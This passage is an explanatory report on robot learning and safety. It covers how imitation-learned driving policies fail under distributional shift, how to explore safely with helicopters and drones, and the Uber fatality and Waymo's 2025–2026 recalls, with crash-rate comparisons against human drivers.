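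De Haan and colleagues created the same problem in video games and simple control tasks by adding the previous action to the policy's input. These policies made almost no errors on recordings held back from training, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra information played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

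In an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a driver that received the car's recent path as well as the current view predicted the actions in held-back demonstrations better than one that received only the view. But when it had to drive, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4, although these counts varied widely. *DriveMLP* (2026) cites a loss of nearly 10 percentage points in closed-loop performance from giving a planner extra information about the car's own state.

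ALVINN had a similar fault. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction. Going the other way, it swerved from side to side because the network had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then either ask the expert about the situations where versions using different inputs disagree most, or let the versions act and compare their rewards. This required far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger. But a camera image doesn't provide "brake light" and "pedestrian" as separate inputs, so a system has to learn to separate them first.

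### Recorded drives and closed-loop tests

A test on recorded drives shows the policy an image, compares its output with the expert's action or scores its plan, and then shows another recorded image, which is the same however bad the output was. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it sees next, so errors can build up, and the car's brake light stays off until the policy brakes.

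*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) calls a low error on held-back recordings "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability". The experiments with previous actions and recent paths show that the policy with the lower error can even be the worse driver. Within a single training run on the system from their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues saw the error on recordings keep falling while performance in use got worse.

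Recent driving models still do much worse when they drive in simulation than when their plans are scored on recorded drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for turns at junctions. On a benchmark that uses recorded drives, four leading models produced successful plans for 86 to 95 percent of turns. When the same models drove through junctions in photorealistic simulators, they completed only 9 to 68 percent, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

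The researchers found that one model made more errors when it drove on from positions it had reached itself. Its plan left a one-metre corridor around the human path in 12 percent of images from those positions, compared with 2 to 3 percent of images inside junctions at positions from a recorded human drive. The researchers also took turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. Between a fifth and a third of the turns then failed, but only when the car was rotated to one particular side, which was not the same for every model. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

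Correcting small heading errors had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, and the car then completed 36 of 71 turns it had previously failed. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, it completed 3. Most of the models did much better on straight roads, where a car that drifts can steer back. This fits the condition in the DAgger analysis, since an error does little harm when there is time to undo it.

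The team then applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model that wasn't designed for such turns. Training on recorded drives raised its success rate from 19 to 51 percent in one simulator, and the closed-loop stage raised it to 76 percent. They also tried a method closer to Pomerleau's, pushing the car off its line and training the model on the way back. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without the new data. But it was no better at turns when it wasn't pushed, perhaps because its own errors differed from the ones the engineers had chosen.

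## Why can a robot destroy itself while learning?

With behaviour cloning, a robot doesn't have to experiment, but it can't find anything better than what the expert did. Reinforcement learning lets it look for better actions by trial and error, but some trials can do damage that later learning can't undo. The usual example is a robot helicopter, which can crash after a few bad control inputs.

### Exploring and exploiting

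At every step, a learning robot can either exploit, by taking the action that looks best so far, or explore, by trying actions to learn more about them. One common way to explore is to pick an action at random on a small share of steps, say 1 percent. Another is optimism, which means scoring every rarely tried action as if it would earn the highest possible reward. This sends the robot towards whatever is unfamiliar until it has enough data there.

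Both methods are tolerable in a video game. When the kart in Super Tux Kart fell off its floating track, the only consequence was a poor lap. In flight, random actions may do little harm if they are brief. A controller that acts 50 times a second and chooses at random 1 percent of the time makes one random move every two seconds on average, and each lasts a fiftieth of a second. Optimism is more dangerous because it is persistent. If the helicopter has never flown nose-down near the ground, an optimistic method assumes that doing so earns the top reward and plans a way to do it.

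*Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) argues that E³, then a leading algorithm for reinforcement learning in unfamiliar surroundings, could destroy the system it was learning to control. E³ repeatedly steers toward situations whose outcomes it can't yet predict, then switches to earning reward once its model of the world is accurate enough. Its inventors, Kearns and Singh, had proved that it achieves nearly the best possible performance in a reasonable number of steps. But for a helicopter, the situations it can't yet predict include some that end in a crash, and in a chemical plant they may include an explosion.

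Proofs of this kind tend to assume ergodicity, which means that the right policy will eventually take the system from any state to any other, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. A wrecked helicopter can't take off again, so the assumption is false for helicopters. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent.

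### What one unrecoverable action costs

Suppose a helicopter can make 1,000 flights in its working life, each worth 1 point. Its owners use the first 100 flights to try new manoeuvres. These flights earn nothing, and each has a 1 percent chance of destroying the helicopter. The chance that it survives all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Suppose also that the lessons double the value of every later flight. The expected total is then

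0.366 × 900 × 2 ≈ 659 points,

compared with 1,000 for a helicopter that never explores. The lessons would have to triple the value of each remaining flight just to break even.

Now suppose that a crash only puts the helicopter out of service for the equivalent of five flights. The 100 trials cause one crash on average, so the expected total is about (900 − 5) × 2 = 1,790 points. The trials are now well worth making, even though the odds of a crash are the same. An owner with enough money can make some permanent losses temporary by buying another helicopter and training it on the old one's data, but this doesn't help a person hit by the helicopter.

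The usual reward formula, which discounts future rewards, can understate the loss from destroying a robot. With the discount factor γ of 0.9 that Kendall and colleagues used for their car, one point per step forever is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points today. An action that earned 11 extra points and then destroyed the robot would count as good. The fault would then lie in the objective rather than the exploration, and the designer would have to add a penalty for crashing.

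### Is there a real crash behind the example?

Amodei and colleagues use the helicopter crash as an example of the dangers of exploration. In an interview published by Conn, Amodei said the example had arisen with robots people had actually built, but he then described the crash as something that could happen. In a talk on the same research agenda, he mentioned, without giving details, that an earlier speaker had discussed helicopter crashes.

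Documented cases of a learning algorithm wrecking a helicopter through its own exploration are hard to find. The clearest account of a crash, in a footnote by Abbeel and Ng, involves a human pilot who was exploring the helicopter's limits and moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges. This overstrained the rotor head, which disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng call this their first crash, which implies that there were others, and a learned controller may have caused some of them.

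The pilot was doing by hand roughly what E³ would do automatically, so the accident supports the warning about exploration. The lack of a similar case with an algorithm in control is weak evidence that exploration is safe, because the researchers who built learning helicopters took care not to let them explore.

### Learning to fly from a pilot

Bagnell and Schneider had a helicopter hovering under a learned controller by 2001. About two years later, Ng, Kim and colleagues described in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* how they taught a Yamaha R-50 helicopter to hover and then to fly competition manoeuvres. The R-50 was 3.6 metres long and worth about $70,000.

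The researchers first had a human pilot fly the helicopter for several minutes while a computer recorded the controls and the helicopter's motion. They used 339 seconds of this data to build a model that predicts the helicopter's next movement from its current motion and the control inputs, and kept another 140 seconds for testing. Because a crash would be expensive and dangerous, they also checked whether the real helicopter's motion stayed within the model's predicted margin of error over various lengths of time.

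The reinforcement learning then took place entirely in simulation. To score a candidate policy, the computer ran it through 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds each. That totals 17.5 minutes, about three times the length of the flight data used to build the model. Every candidate faced the same random disturbances, so a policy couldn't score higher just by luck.

The simulator also did the opposite of optimistic exploration. It based its predictions mostly on recorded moments similar to the current one. When it had too little suitable data to make a prediction, it counted the helicopter as crashed and deducted 50,000 points. Policies that strayed far from the pilot's demonstrations were therefore likely to score terribly, even if they would not have crashed in reality.

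On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable and held a hover more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. Ng and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to fly the same helicopter, with a different learning method, had worked in simulation but failed in the air. By 2004, Ng and other colleagues had a helicopter hovering upside down.

### Why a demonstration can replace exploration

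In 2005, Abbeel and Ng gave a theoretical reason why this approach can work. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A teacher performs the task, and a computer records it.
2. Engineers fit a model to all the data so far and find the policy that does best in that model.
3. The robot tries the policy.
4. If it does about as well as the teacher, they stop. Otherwise they add the new data and return to step 2.

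The robot never takes an action just to learn from it. To show that it still learns enough, Abbeel and Ng start from a limit on how misleading a model can be. Suppose a run lasts H steps and earns between 0 and R points per step. In familiar situations, the model's probabilities for what happens next are within ε of the true ones, and the policy has at most a chance η of leaving those situations during the run. The model's estimate of the policy's total score is then wrong by at most

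H²εR + ηHR.

With H = 100, R = 1, ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, the limit is 0.2 points out of a possible 100. It holds even if the model is completely wrong about situations that the policy almost never reaches, such as a spin or a steep dive.

With enough data from the teacher, the model is accurate wherever the teacher usually goes, so it gives a good estimate of the teacher's score. The new policy is the one that scores best in the model, so its predicted score is at least as high as the teacher's. If the policy does much worse in reality, that prediction was too high. By the limit above, this can happen only if the policy has a real chance of reaching situations that the model predicts badly. A failed test therefore tends to produce data from those situations, which can be used to correct the model. Each part of the model needs only a limited amount of correction, and Abbeel and Ng prove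 that the number of rounds stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

In practice, their helicopter still entered unfamiliar situations, but only on routes that the model rated highly. They had flown many dozens of such policies, and none had jerked the helicopter back and forth the way the human pilot deliberately did before the crash.

The theorem limits how many tests fail, but not how badly. It also assumes that every test starts fresh, but a real helicopter can start again only if it survived the previous test. The claim that these policies are gentler than exploratory ones comes from experience with the helicopter, not from the proof.

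### Flips, rolls and landings without an engine

The Stanford group then applied the procedure to aerobatics with a smaller helicopter, about 1.4 metres long. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues write in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006) that exploration policies are not designed to fly well and would "invariably" cause crashes. Their pilot instead spent five minutes moving each control back and forth at different rates. The resulting model was good enough for flips and rolls without further rounds, but funnels, in which the helicopter circles with its nose or tail pointing at the centre, took two more. No manoeuvre took more than three rounds.

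All the data came from upright flight, because the sensors were less accurate when the helicopter was upside down. A flip would normally be a severe distributional shift, but the model still worked because the researchers had built some physics into it. Apart from gravity, the forces on a helicopter, measured relative to its own body, don't depend on its orientation. Most of what the model had learned from upright flight therefore also applied to inverted flight.

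Learning the objective was also dangerous. The reward had 24 parts, such as squared errors in position and abrupt changes in the controls, and the researchers first used an algorithm that infers the parts' relative weights from a pilot's flying. The algorithm works by trial and error, and many of the intermediate weightings it produced were unsafe to fly, so the researchers adjusted the weights by hand instead.

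Harder manoeuvres needed more help from the pilot. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, collected 20 minutes of general flight data and about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre, and usually kept the best five. In some aggressive manoeuvres, their general model had mispredicted vertical acceleration by up to 3g (three times the acceleration due to gravity), partly because it ignored the air the rotor had set in motion. The demonstrations let them correct the model along the path the helicopter would fly.

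The computer could then fly whole airshows. In one of them, its average position error fell from 3.29 metres on the first attempt to 1.75 metres after the group added data from the computer's own flights. The computer also made 25 landings with the engine off and never damaged the helicopter. Abbeel and colleagues admit that the assumptions of the 2005 proof almost certainly don't hold for a real helicopter, but they found that the procedure worked very well anyway.

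These results depended on an expert who could already fly most of the manoeuvres. The computer went somewhat further than the expert's examples. After demonstrations of ordinary flips, it performed "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. But learning from demonstrations offers little help with a task that nobody knows how to do.

### A drone that crashed 11,500 times

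Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, took the opposite approach and built a drone whose only purpose was to crash. It flew simple paths into random objects 11,500 times. They wanted to teach a drone to avoid obstacles by sight, and thought that human pilots would supply too little data and that simulated images were too unlike real ones.

The flights provided examples of what a drone sees when it is about to hit something, and of safe flying along the same paths. Gandhi and colleagues trained a policy on both, and it steered a drone through very cluttered spaces, including some with people moving around. A skilled pilot would have provided few examples of imminent collisions, just as Pomerleau's driver provided none of a van leaving the road.

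This worked because the drone survived each crash or the researchers could repair it. Destroying 11,500 helicopters at the price of Ng's would have cost about $800 million. The researchers had also accepted every crash in advance, so the drone didn't need a way to assess which ones were worth the risk. Their method is reasonable for a light machine in a room where it can't hurt anyone, but it would be indefensible for a car.

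*VizFlyt* (2025), which describes a system for teaching and research, notes that frequent crashes make tests among real obstacles slow and expensive, even with small drones. In its system, a real drone flies in open space while a computer feeds it realistic images of obstacles that aren't there, so the drone can make a mistake without hitting a real obstacle. Because the motors and the air are real, the simulator only has to reproduce what the camera would see.

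### Rules, boundaries and ways back

Demonstrations and simulation let a robot learn about danger without being exposed to it. If it still has to explore in the real world, it needs another way to tell which actions are safe enough to try.

Engineers can write an override by hand, such as a rule that makes a helicopter ignore its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is easy and often sensible, but someone has to anticipate every danger and choose the right response. A helicopter usually climbs by increasing its rotor's upward thrust. When it is upside down during a flip, the same command would push it towards the ground, so Abbeel and colleagues had to reverse the thrust at that point. An altitude rule also would not have helped the helicopter whose rotor head broke apart.

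Another option is to let the robot experiment freely where no action can do much harm, such as high above an empty field. This region can grow as the robot learns. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that tries an action only if the data so far show it to be safe. The algorithm judges safety using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from nearby measurements and gives a margin of error.

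Suppose a drone has a safety margin of 4 units at 5 metres per second, and engineers know that the margin shrinks by at most 1 unit for each extra metre per second. The drone can safely try any speed up to 9 metres per second. If it then measures a margin of 3 units at 7 metres per second, it can go up to 10. But this works only if the margin changes gradually and the drone can measure it. If the engineers judge safety by how steadily the drone flies, they may get no warning from a part that works normally until it snaps.

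Moldovan and Abbeel define safe exploration as exploration from which the robot can return. A Mars rover might drive into a crater whose sides are too steep for it to climb. It would be undamaged, but it could not explore anywhere else. Their method favours unfamiliar places, as other exploration methods do, but only allows policies that leave the rover a way to return. In their experiments, which included a problem with Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods, presumably because a rover that gets stuck stops learning.

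Finding the best policy that meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore search a smaller set of policies that are certain to be safe, and may miss better ones. Even this requires solving a large optimisation problem at every step, which the 2016 algorithm was designed to avoid. A more basic limitation is that the definition protects only the robot's freedom to move, so a delivery robot that knocks someone over still counts as safe if it can drive back to where it started.

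A safety filter applies a similar idea to one action at a time. Before the robot acts, the filter uses a model to check whether a trusted backup policy could still rescue it afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. Suppose a helicopter is diving at 10 metres per second, and the backup needs half a second to react and can then slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The helicopter drops 5 metres before the backup reacts and 10 more before the descent stops, so the filter has to step in at 15 metres or higher. If the model is wrong and the backup can slow the descent only half as fast, the filter has to step in at 25 metres or higher. If it steps in at 15, the helicopter hits the ground at about 7 metres per second.

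The filter is therefore only as reliable as its model, and models tend to be least accurate in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot most needs a filter. The Stanford group's general model had errors of up to 3g, almost six times the maximum braking deceleration in this example.

Designers can also add a limit on accidents to the training, such as by seeking the policy with the highest reward among those that crash on at most one flight in 1,000. To confirm that rate with 95 percent confidence from flights alone, they would need about 3,000 flights without a crash, because a policy that crashes on one flight in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of completing that many safely (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The limit applies to the finished policy, so the robot may still exceed it many times during training.

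The remaining option is human supervision, which the Twizy's developers relied on when they put a safety driver in the car. A person can't approve 50 control inputs a second, but can take over if given a warning and enough time. In *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*, Oremus (2008) describes how shifting clouds made the ground camera lose sight of the Stanford helicopter, so the computer could no longer track the helicopter's position. The computer beeped, the researchers took the controls, and the helicopter landed safely.

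## How have driverless cars failed on public roads?

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone instead of supervising the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she was walking into the car's lane.

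The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding so that false alarms wouldn't cause hard braking. The car started to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Without the delay it still couldn't have stopped in time, but full braking could have cut its speed to roughly 17 miles per hour. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its oversight of its drivers.

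### The recall filings

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. It provides over half a million trips a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Much of the public record of its failures comes from recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), with a history of the problem and a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so it usually handles a recall by sending them new software or restricting where they can drive.

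Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Five more recalls followed between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Date filed | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that were still loading or unloading |
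| 26E026 | May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads |
| 26E035 | June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones |
| 26E086 | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going |
| 26E087 | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of an officer who had stopped them |

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

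In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had passed stopped school buses. Its software has features that keep a car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These caused no such trouble until a new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out.

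Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this fault. It updated the cars between November 5 and 17 so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. While the problem was still under review, Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had stopped operating while Austin's school buses were running, as requested, and whether it planned a recall.

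The violations continued. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles* reports that by December 5 Austin's school district knew of 20 and Atlanta's knew of six, and that the most recent Austin citation came after Waymo said it had fixed the software. CBT News reports that the Austin district counted five violations in November and one on December 1, though some of the November cases may have involved cars that didn't yet have the update.

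*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes a later case. On January 12, 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a prompt asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In this preliminary account, the car stopped correctly and went ahead after the assistant's mistake, which is a different sequence from the one in the recall.

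On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier fix worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

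Waymo's software fix may have reduced the rate of school bus incidents, even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the roughly nine school months that followed, the rate would have fallen from five a month to about two. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden in the public filing, so the actual rates can't be checked. Still, a complete fix should have brought the rate close to zero.

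### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove into it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described this behaviour and warned that it could lead to loss of control, but didn't explain why the car didn't stop.

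Waymo responded the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads when those roads might flood. In effect, it shrank the operational design domain without changing how a car behaves when it encounters deep water. NHTSA told the company that it had not yet supplied a remedy and would have to amend its report.

The restriction wasn't enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Such a rule depends on knowing in advance where the water will be, and a street can flood before a forecast or map shows it.

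### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. They started having trouble with construction zones the following spring, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents.

Six of them were in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. The cars drove past signs closing the entrance ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that a car he rode in that month sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, while police pursued it.

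Waymo said its software might have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on June 16. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help. Its cars began returning to the freeways on June 25.

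The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6 the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

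In a separate incident that month, a Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan had found the manoeuvre confusing at first, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

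California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incidents. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on November 19.

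### An officer's hand signal

The other recall filed that day stems from a collision on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, citing the filing, reports that an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

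A human driver would normally assume the instruction still applied while a truck went past. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, about four months after the collision. It finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

In the most serious open case, which has involved no recall, a Waymo car hit and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

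### Tesla and Zoox

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also filed a recall in May 2025, after a collision in Las Vegas in which its software wrongly predicted how another car would move. In December 2025 it recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near intersections or stop in the path of oncoming traffic. Zoox had found 62 such cases in a little over three months.

The federal investigations of Tesla are mostly about its driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, into traffic violations, based on 58 incident reports (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). NHTSA also began examining Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after its launch in Austin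 (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). These investigations don't establish that the systems are defective.

Waymo drives far more than Zoox or Tesla without anyone at the wheel, so it has more chances to fail in ways that a regulator will notice. Zoox's fleet is much smaller, and a Tesla with a supervising driver isn't comparable to a robotaxi without one. Waymo's longer list of recalls therefore doesn't show that its cars are worse.

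### What fixing one case at a time can do

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes on freeways. Each time, the company restricted the cars and changed its software or procedures, but cars entered closed lanes again.

The June update did not solve the problem, and the filings give only a rough idea of how much it helped. They list 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The fleet in the later recall was about 16 percent larger, so incidents per vehicle per day fell by around 30 percent. This is weak evidence of improvement, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the number of freeway miles in each period isn't public.

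Repairing a known case can improve a whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns to watch for cones improves only their own driving. Waymo's June update reached all of its driverless cars within two weeks. If the faults come from a few common situations, a few updates can remove most of them.

It works much less well if there are many rare situations. Construction crews can close a lane with signs, cones, barriers, parked trucks or a person waving a flag, in almost any combination. The Good–Turing estimate, a rule from statistics, gives a rough idea of how much remains after each known kind of case has been fixed. It puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at

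number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents.

Suppose that 6 of the 24 freeway incidents were each the only one of their kind. Then about 25 percent (6/24) of future incidents would be of kinds not yet seen. Even perfect fixes for all 24 incidents would not prevent those. The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that conditions stay the same, but neither is quite true when several cars enter the same zone and the company keeps expanding to new cities.

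An update can also introduce a fault. The school bus problem began when a change to the prediction software interacted badly with an older feature meant to help buses. Engineers therefore have to test each release on situations that earlier versions handled well, as well as those that prompted the change.

Restrictions are quicker and can be more reliable, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. But passengers lose the service, and the company gains no experience of the difficult situation unless it collects it some other way. Waymo, for example, has said it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

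### How the crash rate compares with human drivers

A count of failures means little without the distance driven. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the crash rate per million miles was falling. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with no human driver.

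The most detailed published comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles, is by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They took the crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA and divided them by the miles its cars had driven without a human driver. For human drivers, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. The reduction is then

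1 − (Waymo crashes / Waymo miles) / (human crashes / human miles).

Several adjustments make the two rates more comparable. The human figures cover passenger vehicles on surface streets and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The human injury rate was also raised because many minor crashes are never reported to police.

They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian. The pedestrian figure matches a claim by Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, that its cars have twelve times fewer such crashes than human drivers. In September 2026 Waymo said its cars had 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had.

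Waymo employees did all the research for the 2025 comparison. The company publishes its crash data, so others can check the arithmetic, but its staff chose the benchmark and the adjustments. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re relies less on police records. It examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than among human drivers.

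Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without automatic braking. An attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. The insurance study accounted for newer cars by comparing Waymo with recent models, and the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86 and 90 percent, but it couldn't separate careful drivers from careless ones.

Waymo can also avoid difficult miles. When it suspends service during a storm, its cars have no crashes, but people who have to get home still drive, and some of them crash. Benchmarks based on surface streets also don't measure how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo began regular service only after the period covered by the 2025 comparison.

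Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the US average of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in fewer than two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so a single crash more or less would change the result substantially.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding. An 85 percent reduction means that human drivers crash more than six times as often, and no single adjustment seems likely to explain a gap that large. The cars very probably cause fewer injuries than average human drivers would on the kinds of streets the studies covered.

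### How a safer fleet can keep failing

A low average can hide a high rate in a rare situation. Suppose that 0.1 percent of all miles pass through a construction zone. Human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 8 in construction zones. A driverless fleet has 0.8 on ordinary roads and 80 in construction zones. The averages are

human drivers: 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 8 ≈ 4.00

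driverless fleet: 0.999 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 80 ≈ 0.88.

The fleet is 78 percent safer than human drivers overall but ten times as dangerous in construction zones. Making it as safe as human drivers in those zones would lower its overall crash rate only from 0.88 to 0.81, so someone watching that rate would hardly notice the problem or the fix.

The real incidents are even harder to see in the crash statistics, because none of the 11 in closed freeway lanes caused a crash. At half a million trips a week, there was about one incident per 260,000 trips in that period, though the rate per freeway trip must have been higher. The lack of collisions is only mildly reassuring, because even if each incident had an independent 24 percent chance of causing one, there would have been a 5 percent chance of no collisions in all 11.

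Failures in a fleet also tend to come in groups. Human drivers differ, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one misreads a layout, those behind it can make the same mistake. Five cars entered Phoenix construction zones on one day, seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another, and three did so on November 9.

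Although passengers and other road users benefit from the lower average crash rate, road workers and schoolchildren face much of the risk from these faults. Before the cars can return to California's freeways, the state's DMV requires evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and a better overall crash rate wouldn't show that.

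## How well do cars and robots cope with new conditions, and what helps?

An incident on the road usually involves several unusual things at once, so researchers can rarely tell how much each one mattered. In a simulator, they can change one thing, keep everything else the same, and measure how much worse the car drives.

### One hundred pairs of routes

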